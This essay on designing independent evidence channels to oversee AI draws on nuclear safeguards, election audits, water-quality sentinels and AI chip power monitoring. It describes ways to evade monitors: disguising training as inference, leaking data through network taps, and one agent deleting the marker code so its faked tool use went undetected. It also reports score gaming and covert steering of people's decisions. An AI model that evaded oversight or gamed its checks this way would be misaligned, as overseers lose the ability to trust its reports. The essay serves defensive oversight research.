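Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check. A plant first reports what it received, processed, shipped and discarded, which shows how much it should have left. Inspectors then weigh the containers, measure their radiation and take small samples for a laboratory. If they measure less than the plant should have, the plant has to explain the gap.

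Many gaps in uranium accounts are innocent, because uranium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, but a government can hide other uses of the uranium among them. In 1998 Iran declared that it had lost 13.1 kg of uranium oxide while experimenting with reactor fuel. The November 2003 edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* reports that Iran had made 6.9 kg of it into targets for a research reactor and had separated a small amount of plutonium from some of them.

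Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The IAEA's traditional seal is a metal cap that closes over a loop of wire. Before issuing a cap, the agency records the random scratches inside it. An inspector later cuts the seal off and takes it to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the record. If the seal is genuine and intact, inspectors can be fairly confident that nobody has opened the container and do not have to measure its contents again.

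The agency's modern cameras sit in tamper-evident housings and attach a digital signature to each image, a code calculated from the image and a secret key inside the camera. If someone alters the image during transmission or storage, the signature no longer matches. The signature does not prove that the scene itself is genuine. A correctly signed image could show a dummy container, much as the vault camera in the Alignment Research Center's example could show a fake diamond. Inspectors therefore also measure the material.

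The host country also has to leave the equipment in place. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, and the agency later reported that it had lost continuous knowledge of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had produced.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before 1991, routine inspections in Iraq covered only the material and places Iraq had declared. In November 1990, inspectors confirmed that all the declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad was there. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had also been preparing to extract weapons material from the declared fuel between inspections, until bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work.

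The inspectors were right about the fuel in November, but they would have found the same fuel whether or not Iraq had a secret programme elsewhere. Better seals and cameras would not have helped, because Iraq controlled where they went by choosing what to declare.

The IAEA responded by looking for signs of undeclared work. In the mid-1990s it began sampling dust and surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

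### Swipe samples at Kalaye Electric

To take a swipe sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. The IAEA sends it to outside laboratories under a code number, so the analysts do not know which country it came from. They look for uranium particles, often a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure the share of uranium-235 in each. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more. Particles lodge in cracks and travel on shoes and clothing, so removing them all from a workshop is hard.

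In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it had made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, but denied testing any centrifuges with nuclear material. The IAEA's reports describe what followed:

- March: Iran refuses to open one of the workshop's buildings, saying that it is used for storage and that no keys are available.
- July: Iran refuses to allow swipe samples.
- August: Iran allows the samples. Inspectors notice that someone has considerably altered the premises since March.
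- September: the IAEA tells Iran that the samples contain particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that do not match anything Iran has declared.
- October: Iran admits that it tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas.

Iran said the building work was to convert a storage facility into a laboratory. The IAEA's August 2003 report warned that the work might make the swipe samples less accurate. Finding nothing would have been weak evidence for Iran's account, because Iran had had five months to clean up.

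The material accounts had separately shown that two small cylinders of uranium gas, imported in 1991, were 1.9 kg short. Iran suggested that the valves had leaked in storage, where summer temperatures reached 55°C. Centrifuge experts working for the IAEA had also concluded that Iran could not have developed the machines at its Natanz plant without testing them with uranium gas. In October Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas at Kalaye and had enriched uranium to 1.2%. The accounts, the swipes and the experts' judgement could each have been wrong, but probably for different reasons, so their agreement was strong evidence.

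But tests that reached 1.2% enrichment could not explain the highly enriched particles. Iran blamed contamination on imported centrifuge parts. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran* stressed that inspectors had found only individual particles, on imported equipment. Experts put the amount needed for a bomb at about 21 kg. In 2005, after comparing the particles with parts from the supplier country, the IAEA concluded that the evidence tended to support Iran's explanation for most of them.

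A method that can detect a single particle will also detect contamination brought in from another country. In the same investigation, laboratories found undeclared depleted uranium in samples from Iran's research reactor. Iran suggested that the uranium came from shielded containers bought abroad. The IAEA compared the results with samples from the countries that supplied the containers and concluded that Iran's explanation was possible.

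Traces can also remain after the people who could explain them have gone. Seed Daily reports that inspectors took samples in 2024 at three places in Syria allegedly linked to Deir Ezzor, a suspected reactor site that Israel bombed in 2007. They found many particles of chemically processed natural uranium at one of them. Syria's current authorities said they had no information that might explain the particles.

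Swipe sampling protects every stage of the evidence channel once inspectors are inside, because they choose the surface, carry the cloth and send it to laboratories the host does not run. Overseers still have to trust the inspectors and laboratories, and the host can delay entry, as Iran did at the Kalaye Electric site.

### Software independence in elections

Some voting machines store votes only in electronic memory. If a candidate disputes the result, officials can read the machine's total again, but they have nothing to compare it with. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a standard that excludes such machines. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome of an election.

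Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, considers it effectively impossible to prove that complex software is correct, and the standard does not require such proof. He recommends instead, "Verify the election results, not the voting system." The utility's AI would fail an equivalent standard, because a fault in it could change what the board believes about the water without the board being able to notice.

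In a common software-independent system, voters mark paper ballots, a scanner counts them, and officials keep the paper. If a faulty scanner produces the wrong result, people can find the error by counting the ballots by hand. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the error without rerunning the election, which intact ballots make possible.

He doubts that testing the machines could replace the paper. Someone could signal to malicious software that a test was under way, and it would then behave correctly, as Volkswagen's software did on test rollers. Using two machines from different makers would be hard to arrange and might still leave the result dependent on software.

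An election with paper ballots can still have parts that are not software-independent. If a polling station records who has voted only on an electronic list, nobody can independently check whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters.

### A risk-limiting audit with numbers

Paper ballots are useful only if someone examines them. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence for the reported winner or have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong outcome in place.

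Suppose the scanners report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. The BRAVO method, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each ballot for A multiplies the score by 1.1 (A's reported share divided by one half), and each ballot for B multiplies it by 0.9. The audit stops and confirms A's win if the score reaches 20 (1 divided by 0.05).

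If 600 ballots split exactly as reported, 330 for A and 270 for B, the score is 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, and the officials can stop.

If the election was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9. The average multiplier is 1, so the expected score stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If B won, the probability is lower. If A really received 48%, a typical sample of 600 ballots would give a score of about 0.004. The audit would almost certainly continue to a full hand count, which would show that B won.

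The number of ballots an audit needs depends on how close the race was and hardly at all on the number of voters. When the reported result is correct, the audit needs about 150 ballots on average for a 60–40 result, 600 for 55–45 and 15,000 for 51–49. The election officials check only whether errors were large enough to change the winner, whereas an auditor checking the utility's log looks for false records.

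The audit works only if the paper still shows what voters chose. Someone who could replace ballots in a warehouse could make them match a false count, and the audit would confirm the wrong winner. Officials guard against this with locked rooms, numbered seals and signed records of every transfer, and by comparing the number of ballots with the number of people who voted. The audit's 5% does not include the chance that these precautions fail.

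Machine-printed paper has a further weakness because the voter has to notice any errors. Rivest's definition assumes that enough voters check. In 2020 Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a mock election in which machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. When nobody prompted participants to check, only about 7% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Hand-marked ballots mostly avoid this problem.

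Paper ballots that voters have marked or checked protect the sensing and storage stages, and the hand count protects interpretation. The public still has to trust the custody of the ballots, the randomness of the draw and the people who read the ballots.

### Measuring the power used by AI chips

Some proposed treaties would limit the training of very large AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international body verify how its members use AI chips. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off. The inspected party is the company or government that runs the data centre. Inspectors mainly need to determine whether its chips are training a model or doing permitted inference (using a finished model to answer requests).

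AI chips measure their own power use, but the operator's software reads those measurements and could invent them or replay old ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test that instead used a probe clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip. From five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, a program distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. Training stands out mainly because the chip periodically updates the model's parameters, which it does not do during inference.

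Four methods of disguising training as inference slowed the training by 28% to 69%. Each disguise was tested against a detector trained on the other three. The detectors caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. That disguise mixed short updates to a small part of the model with ordinary inference. Adding a rule to flag the brief dip in power during each update raised its detection rate to at least 98%.

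A verifier who checks only whether power use matches the operator's declared work does not need to anticipate disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on one H200 GPU with a small language model. The monitor learned only from recordings of declared work, which included writing text, reading users' prompts and sitting idle. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

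The result depends on the recordings. Kimpson used some to train the monitor to recognize declared work and others to set its alarm threshold, and then left out some kinds of work.

| Work used to teach the monitor | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Alarms during declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, reading, idle | Writing, idle | All 188 episodes detected | 1 in 8.8 hours |
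| Writing | Writing | 164 of 188 episodes began during an existing alarm | Almost constant when the chip was idle |
| Writing | Writing, idle | All 188 episodes missed | None |

In the second case, the verifier would know from the constant alarms that something was wrong. In the third, the idle recordings were so unfamiliar to the monitor that they pushed the threshold above the level of hidden training, so the monitor raised no alarm during declared work or training. An operator could deliberately cause a similar failure by secretly training while the verifier made its recordings.

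A challenge test can expose a failed monitor. When Kimpson gave recordings of undisguised training to a failed monitor and a working one, the failed monitor flagged 0.17% of them and the working one flagged 100%. But the test recordings have to resemble the disguised training an operator would try to hide. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the threshold made a monitor miss one disguised run completely, though it still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

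### Power use across a whole data centre

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a single meter for a whole facility, because a probe on every chip would be expensive. When thousands of chips train one model, they alternate between computing together and exchanging results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the facility's power use rises and falls with it. The method looks for this pattern and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

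In simulations, the verifier detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid the training in 73% of recordings. Over a full day, the verifier caught 87% of the disguised runs. In a small real experiment, the disguise required 93% more computing to train a model equally well.

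Nobody has tested the method on a real data centre. Some ordinary inference also has a regular rhythm and could cause false alarms. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm the method relies on. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting another meter on the battery, because its charging and discharging would follow the same rhythm.

Power draw is a poor measure of how much computing took place. The energy needed for each calculation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could therefore run the declared work efficiently and use the energy saved for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these differences in energy use on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116%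 of the chip's maximum output in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format.

That figure is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a way to hide at least 41%. When the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions on the operator, the limit fell to about 6%.

An outside meter can protect every stage of the channel if the verifier owns it and analyses its readings. The verifier still needs physical access, trustworthy recordings and a complete list of the chips. A meter in a declared data centre cannot detect chips in an undeclared one, just as inspections of Iraq's declared fuel did not detect its secret programme.

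### Network taps and secure chips

Another proposal is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre without letting the verifier read it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device on each network link that calculates a hash of the traffic, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and the operator has to produce the matching data. A secure facility then re-runs the work to check that it gives the recorded output.

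Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. The device rewrites unused parts of each message and sends messages on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise hide information in those parts or in the timing.

Nobody has built the device, and its designers say it could still leak a lot of information. Re-running a model does not always give the same text, so the operator could hide a little information in the choice of words. They estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a very large model in under three days. Running models in an exactly repeatable way would prevent most of this leakage. The design also needs guards or inspectors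 to make sure there is no other connection, and it would not stop hidden training whose results stayed inside the data centre.

A third approach builds the measurement into the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss chips that could report their location, how much computing they had done and which other chips they were connected to, or that would run only with a valid licence. This could give more detail than a power meter, but the sensor would be inside a machine that the operator owns and could try to open. O'Gara and colleagues treat both tampering, possibly by governments, and the privacy of the chips' owners as open problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and proof of how a model was trained among the methods that still need research and development.

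If secure hardware worked, it would protect sensing, and it could sign its reports to protect them in transmission and storage. The verifier would have to trust the chip's design, manufacture and resistance to tampering.

### What computing measurements miss about a model's conduct

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. He compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but may have an innocent explanation. The monitor even flagged a training run that discarded every update, so the model learned nothing.

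Power measurements probably cannot distinguish an honest model from a dishonest one of the same size and design, because both would do nearly the same calculations. This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of these experiments tested it. The utility's board could use a meter to detect that someone had retrained the AI in a week when its supplier denied doing so, but not to detect that the AI had described a solvent leak as a sensor anomaly.

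Network hashes would be more useful for checking conduct. If the verifier had a hash of the AI's Monday report, it could detect any later change to the report. The same would apply to a log that the AI sent out of the data centre every hour. A hash protects a record from changes made after it is hashed, but a false report would also get a valid hash, and re-running the model would only reproduce the false report.

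## Designing evidence channels the AI does not control

A hash shows whether someone has changed a record, and a mussel reacts to the water whatever the record states. The utility's board needs several kinds of evidence like these and a plan for acting on them. The cases so far suggest a procedure:

1. List the claims about the AI that the board relies on.
2. Trace the evidence for each claim and mark every stage the AI can write to or filter.
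3. Choose detectors that share the exposure, respond early and give a visible sign.
4. Test each detector with known events.
5. Choose times and places at random and withhold them from the AI.
6. Give people outside the system custody of the evidence and the job of reading it.
7. Fix alarm thresholds and responses in advance.
8. Recalibrate and replace the detectors regularly.

The order of these steps is an inference, and so is the idea that they carry over from rivers and factories to AI. Researchers have tested several of the parts, but nobody has tested the whole procedure on an AI system.

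### Claims, channels and detectors

A claim such as "The water is safe" is too vague to check. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proposes settling four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy, the actions and period the claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records may then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

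Zhao proves that records written only by the audited party can never support a claim that all its actions complied, because the records would look the same if the party had left out a violation. But one genuine record of a violation contradicts the claim. The board should therefore take the AI's log seriously when it shows solvent above the limit, and give it little weight when it doesn't. Making the log tamper-evident does not change this. In a test that Zhao cites, a tamper-evident log kept by the software running an agent exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them.

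The board also has to choose a claim its evidence could settle. If 299 random samples were all below the limit, the county laboratory could show with 95% confidence that the solvent exceeded the limit less than 1% of the time, but it could never show that the solvent stayed below the limit at every tap all year. Collecting those samples at three a week would take almost two years.

For each claim, the board then traces the evidence through sensing, transmission, storage and interpretation, as in the table of the utility's four channels. It should also note what the AI can read and what it built earlier. Interpretation is easy to overlook. *Identifying water contamination* (Haas, 2011) describes an alert from health data in Cincinnati. After a 15-minute conference call in which the water utility reported nothing unusual, officials attributed the alert to a heat wave. They may well have been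 right, but if an AI had run the utility, that report would have come from the AI, and the health data would no longer have been an independent channel.

A good detector responds to the outcome people care about. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), several backup monitors checked that intermediate events had occurred but did not establish that a usable backup existed. Restoring a file from the backup would have been a better check.

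### Challenge tests, random timing and custody

*Standardisation, Quality Assurance and Data Evaluation of Online Biological Alarm Systems* (Wagenvoort, Carpentier and colleagues, 2010) recommends testing a mussel monitor at least once a month. The operator adds a little copper or salt to the water flowing past the mussels and records how many close and for how long. Their closed shells keep the copper out, so the test does not make the mussels less sensitive.

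A challenge test should also include the people who receive the alarm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the work of a developer's AI agents and measuring the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the staff do not. AI developers have tested their automatic monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

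They also warn that such tests probably overstate detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A trivial clue can reveal the test. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) mixed fabricated claims into the material that an AI model was scoring, but left the label "SEED" on them, where the model could read it.

The timing of samples needs the same care. Someone at the county should choose the sampling times and taps at random and tell the technician only on the morning of the visit. The AI may still work out a pattern if it handles the technician's parking permits or the laboratory's invoices. The laboratory should keep part of each sample under seal so another laboratory can repeat a disputed test. The testing laboratory's fee should come from a fund that neither the AI nor the plant's managers control.

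### Thresholds, responses and replacement

At a waterworks in Poznań, Poland, the system shuts down when four of eight mussels close at the same time, according to Smart Water Magazine. GreenEvo's *SYMBIO biomonitoring system* describes a milder response, in which the laboratory takes samples after an alarm. The right threshold depends on how disruptive each response is and how often the mussels close for harmless reasons.

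That rate is easy to underestimate. Wagenvoort and colleagues calculate that five of eight mussels would close together by chance less than once in 22 years, but they treat the probability for a single moment as if it covered a whole day. Correcting this error, but keeping their other assumptions, gives about three times a year. They also assume that mussels close independently, although they report that silt from passing ships, slamming doors and sudden light can close many at once. A utility should therefore count false alarms at its own site for several months before choosing a threshold.

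The board should write down who acts on an alarm, how quickly, and what happens if nobody does. Deciding this in advance also protects the chair from a persuasive briefing by the AI during an alarm. Delays matter more with AI agents because they work fast. In an OpenAI incident described by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An automatic pause would have been quicker, although it would also interrupt innocent work.

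Wagenvoort and colleagues recommend replacing the mussels at least every two months with others from clean water, because mussels from polluted places are less sensitive. Their monitor also sends a regular "OK" message, so the operator can tell whether it has failed or has just detected no pollution. An overseer of AI could similarly repeat the challenge tests after every model change and treat a missing "OK" as an alarm.

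### Seven failures and their counterparts

The table pairs failures of sentinels with similar failures in AI oversight. The pairing is an inference, and the countermeasures would need testing in each setting.

| Failure | In a sentinel | In AI oversight | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity | Mussels barely respond to a pollutant | A monitor checks that a backup job ran, not that the backup works | Challenge tests for each kind of harm |
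| Adaptation | Killifish evolve tolerance to pollution | An AI learns which outputs pass a monitor | Keep the monitor's results out of training and use unfamiliar tests |
| Drift | Lichens begin to reflect nitrogen more than sulphur dioxide | A new model writes down less of its reasoning, so a lack of warnings means less | Recalibrate after every change of model |
| Loss | Crows decline and residents stop calling | An agent turns off its monitor | Send regular "OK" signals to someone outside |
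| Late alarm | Moss reveals pollution from past years | Reviewers read a transcript after the agent has acted | Set time limits and pause the agent automatically |
| False alarm | A passing ship makes the mussels close | A reviewer rejects sound code | Measure the rate on clean cases and confirm with another channel |
| Ignored alarm | Officials at Minamata do not ban the fish | Nobody reads most of the flagged transcripts | Name who must act and what happens if they don't |

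Partial data loss can be worse than a complete breakdown because the detector keeps producing results. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a limit on output length cut off some of the AI's work, mostly in one of the groups being compared. This created an apparent difference between the groups with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large. After the researchers corrected the fault, the p-value was 0.0625. The first p-value gave no sign of the problem, which they found only during a final review of why those rounds had failed. They then changed the software to record cut-off work as a failed measurement.

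Alarms can also go unread when there are too many. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and people review about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest. At that pace, reading 5,000 flags from one serious incident would take about two years. The company could presumably speed up in an emergency, but outsiders don't know by how much.

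### A design for the water utility

The board wants to detect two kinds of contamination. One is a spill that passes the intake in six hours. The other is a slow seep into the pipes that lasts four weeks and reaches a third of the town at a concentration too low for most people to smell. It sets up four channels, all of which report to the county health office:

- Eight mussels live in a tank at the intake. The tank has its own pipe and pump, and its alarm goes to the county.
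- A technician draws three tap samples a week at random times and places and takes them to the county laboratory.
- Clinics send the health office daily counts of symptoms that contaminated water could cause.
- The health office telephones 20 residents a day, drawn at random from property records, and asks whether their water has smelled or tasted odd since the day before.

The calls address a weakness of the complaints line, which depends on residents choosing to ring. Suppose 1% of residents mention an odd smell on a normal day, and 20% do when there is a contaminant that smells. An alarm set at two reports would detect 93% of such contaminations and produce about six false alarms a year. An alarm set at three would detect 79% and produce about one false alarm every three years. The board chooses two, so if half of the likely contaminants smell, the calls detect about 47% of spills.

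Three random samples a week are poor at detecting spills, because there is only about a 10% chance that any of them falls within a particular six hours. They are much better at detecting a seep. Over four weeks, the 12 samples would almost certainly include one from the affected third of the town, so the main risk is that the laboratory does not test for the contaminant.

All the costs and detection rates below are invented. The combined figures include a 10% chance that a common cause, such as a budget cut or interference by the AI, disables every channel.

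| Channel | Cost per year | Spills detected | Seeps detected | Combined miss rate without this channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mussels | $70,000 | 65% | 5% | Spills 44%, seeps 16% |
| Random tap samples | $50,000 | 10% | 90% | Spills 23%, seeps 72% |
| Clinic data | $40,000 | 20% | 20% | Spills 25%, seeps 18% |
| Calls to residents | $45,000 | 47% | 10% | Spills 33%, seeps 17% |
| All four | $205,000 | 78% | 84% | – |

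With all four channels, the board misses 22% of spills and 16% of seeps. A board that worried only about spills might cancel the samples. This would raise its miss rate for spills by about one percentage point, but its miss rate for seeps would rise from 16% to 72%. Clinic data adds little in this example because the solvent causes few recognisable symptoms. It would be much more useful for detecting a germ that has no taste and does not affect mussels.

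EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) evaluated a real system of this kind in Cincinnati, which combined water sensors, customer complaints, health data and security alarms at the city's water facilities from 2008 to 2010. No contamination occurred, so the EPA simulated 2,015 cases. Health data detected 1,706 of them, complaints 693, sensors 649 and security alarms 425. Together they detected 1,971, or 98%. If the four had failed independently, they would have missed about 108 cases, but they missed only 44 because some sources covered gaps in others. For example, sensors could detect a chemical that caused no illness and had no taste or smell. That chemical still accounted for 38 of the 44 misses.

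The 98% figure depends on which contaminants the designers chose to simulate, and none of the simulations included an operator interfering with the detectors. Still, the simulations suggest that a board should choose each new channel to cover what the existing ones miss. EPA (2015) treats laboratory samples in Cincinnati as a way to confirm or rule out contamination after an alert. The utility also needs routine random samples, because the AI may have prevented an alert.

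The board also decides in advance how to respond to alarms. If the mussels raise one, a county officer closes the intake valve by hand for six hours while the reservoir supplies the town, since a command sent through the AI might not arrive. After any other alarm, the technician takes a sample. If two channels raise alarms within a day, the health officer warns residents without waiting for the laboratory. If the mussels and the clinic data each gave 12 false alarms a year, the calls gave six and the samples gave three, false alarms from two channels would coincide about twice a year. The board could require three channels to agree, but it would then warn residents later or not at all in some real cases. In Cincinnati, three or more kinds of detector raised alarms in half of the simulated contaminations, but only once by chance during the whole evaluation.

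### A design for an AI that does research

Suppose an AI at a software company designs experiments, writes the code, runs it and recommends how to train the next model. It reports that a new training method reduces harmful answers by 30%. The managers can make this claim precise by naming the test questions, the version of the code and the rule for counting an answer as harmful. But the AI can change the code, the logs, the results and the report, so none of these is an independent channel.

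The company can start by keeping the checks out of the AI's reach. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes AI agents that analyse data from an X-ray telescope and write their own tools. The operating system prevents the agents from reaching the code that checks those tools. A number can enter a report only if it comes from a recorded output of an approved tool, from the original request, or from a stated place in a published paper.

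Zhou planted 65 defects to test the checks on new tools. Automatic tests stopped 18. A reviewing model, made by a different company from the one behind the model that usually writes the code, stopped 46 of the other 47. This result probably overstates the reviewer's ability, because 11 of the defects came from objections it had raised in earlier work. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect, although most of its objections were about real weaknesses.

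At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 changes were defective, only about one defect would get through. But the checks would also reject about 550 of the 950 sound changes, so more than 90% of rejections would be of sound changes. People who had to read every rejection might soon stop taking them seriously. In Zhou's pipeline, the agents fix the code and resubmit it, which costs money but needs no human attention.

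The company should plant errors in the instructions as well as the code. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) put errors into the guide an AI had to follow, without telling the AI that any existed. A detection counted only if the AI's log identified the error as a defect, named the affected relation and proposed a correction. Without such a rule, an AI could score well by adding a vague warning to everything.

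Suppose the company plants 40 defects in three months and its reviewers find 32. Their sensitivity is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 90%. If they also find 16 real defects, there were probably about 20 in total, provided the real ones are as easy to find as the planted ones. Someone outside the project has to keep a sealed list of the planted defects and remove them all before anybody uses the code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests recording the defects that people find in randomly chosen AI outputs, along with how severe each one is and how long it took to find. These records could show whether the planted defects resemble the real ones.

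Replication can catch mistakes that reviewers cannot see in the code. After the AI has submitted its results, a person or another team chooses some of them and repeats those experiments on machines the AI has never had access to. Suppose 10 of 200 results are false and a replication exposes a false result 80% of the time. Repeating 20 results at random would give a 57% chance of exposing at least one false result, and repeating 60 would give about 94%. The company should also repeat every result that an important decision depends on.

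The cost of repeating an experiment depends on the field. Zhou ran one telescope analysis six times, and each run cost between $38 and $121 in AI model fees. Repeating the training of a large model would cost far more, so the company might repeat only a smaller version of the experiment.

A separate machine offers little protection if it runs the same faulty code. In Zhou's project, a person found that a trusted, human-written program was dropping data from one of the telescope's three detectors. Every replication that used the program would have lost the same data. Replicators should therefore start from the raw data and write at least the critical parts of the code themselves.

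They should also look for patterns across the results. When Zhou's pipeline repeated a published analysis, all 14 measurements agreed with the originals within the chosen margin of error, but all ten measurements related to the degree of polarisation were lower than the published ones. The pipeline reported this offset but did not find the cause. A separate project traced it to how the analysis weighted the data.

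### Where the analogy breaks down

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training an AI on human feedback optimises its research to look correct to human reviewers. The errors that remain may then be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose reviewers notice 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and an AI makes 100 of each. They catch half of the 200 errors. Training on their corrections then reduces the obvious errors to 10 and the subtle ones to 90. The AI makes half as many errors as before, but the reviewers now catch only 18% of them. A challenge test with the old mix of defects would still show a 50% catch rate. The company therefore needs to base new planted defects on errors that reviewers recently missed, and to keep the results of its most important tests out of training.

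An AI can also alter its sentinel directly, whereas a fish that becomes tolerant of a poison still cannot remove the part of the tank that measures its response. Zhou describes earlier research on a coding agent that could modify itself and scored better when its model faked fewer uses of a tool. The agent's software logged a marker each time it really used a tool, and a script counted the copies of that marker in faked uses. The agent deleted the code that wrote the marker, so its model had no marker to copy and the script found no fakes. The agent received a perfect score, although its model continued to fake tool use.

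Some claims leave no physical trace for an overseer to check. A log can show that a manager approved an email, but according to Zhao, no record can show what the manager understood or intended. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. A record of those decisions would show only that people had made them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest submitting deliberately flawed proposals and measuring how often managers reject them. This tests the managers' general judgement but does not reveal whether the AI steered a particular decision.

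The analogy is therefore strongest where the AI's conduct changes something outside the computer, such as water, money, warehouse stock or a patient's health. It is weaker for code and research, where overseers have to create their own evidence by planting defects and running replications. It is weakest for motives and for advice whose effects may not appear for years. For such claims, the board may have to record "undecidable" and limit what it lets the AI do.

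### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost. Cincinnati's system would cost about $19 million over 20 years, or about $1.25 per resident per year. Contamination is so rare that the EPA thought the financial case depended largely on the system's other uses, such as helping the utility adjust its chlorine. The EPA also warns against applying these costs directly to other utilities, because the project was the first of its kind and included a lot of research. The complaints system cost $1.4 million and the sensors $8.2 million, so a utility with little money could start with the information it already receives, and having the chemist telephone the chair costs almost nothing.

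Too many alarms could also exhaust the people who receive them. Cincinnati's system produced 3,417 false alarms during the evaluation and 84 valid ones, none of them for contamination. False alarms usually exceeded 150 a month in the first year. Faulty equipment caused nearly half of the total, and after repairs, training and better thresholds the average fell to 69 a month. Staff then investigated more than 90% of the alerts. This suggests that people can tolerate frequent false alarms if someone keeps removing the causes, but Cincinnati's staff had federal support and knew that evaluators were watching.

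Residents and staff have a right to know how the county monitors them and the water. The board can publish its methods, its thresholds and, after a delay, its results, and needs to keep only the next draw secret. This is also safer than relying on a secret method, which an AI may have read about during training. Clinics can protect patients' privacy by sending counts without names.

Another AI could read the evidence more cheaply than people can, and for millions of records there may be no alternative. But the choice of model matters. When Zhou compared eight models as reviewers, they caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that had passed the automatic tests, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. A model may also share the errors of the AI it checks. An overseer can reduce the risk by giving the reviewing model original records from outside the overseen system, testing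 it with planted cases, and having a person check a random sample of the records it dismissed.

That person should also read the overseen AI's reports. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), AI research agents gamed their scores in four incidents. In two of these, the agents' reports described the exploit before the operator found it in the scores.
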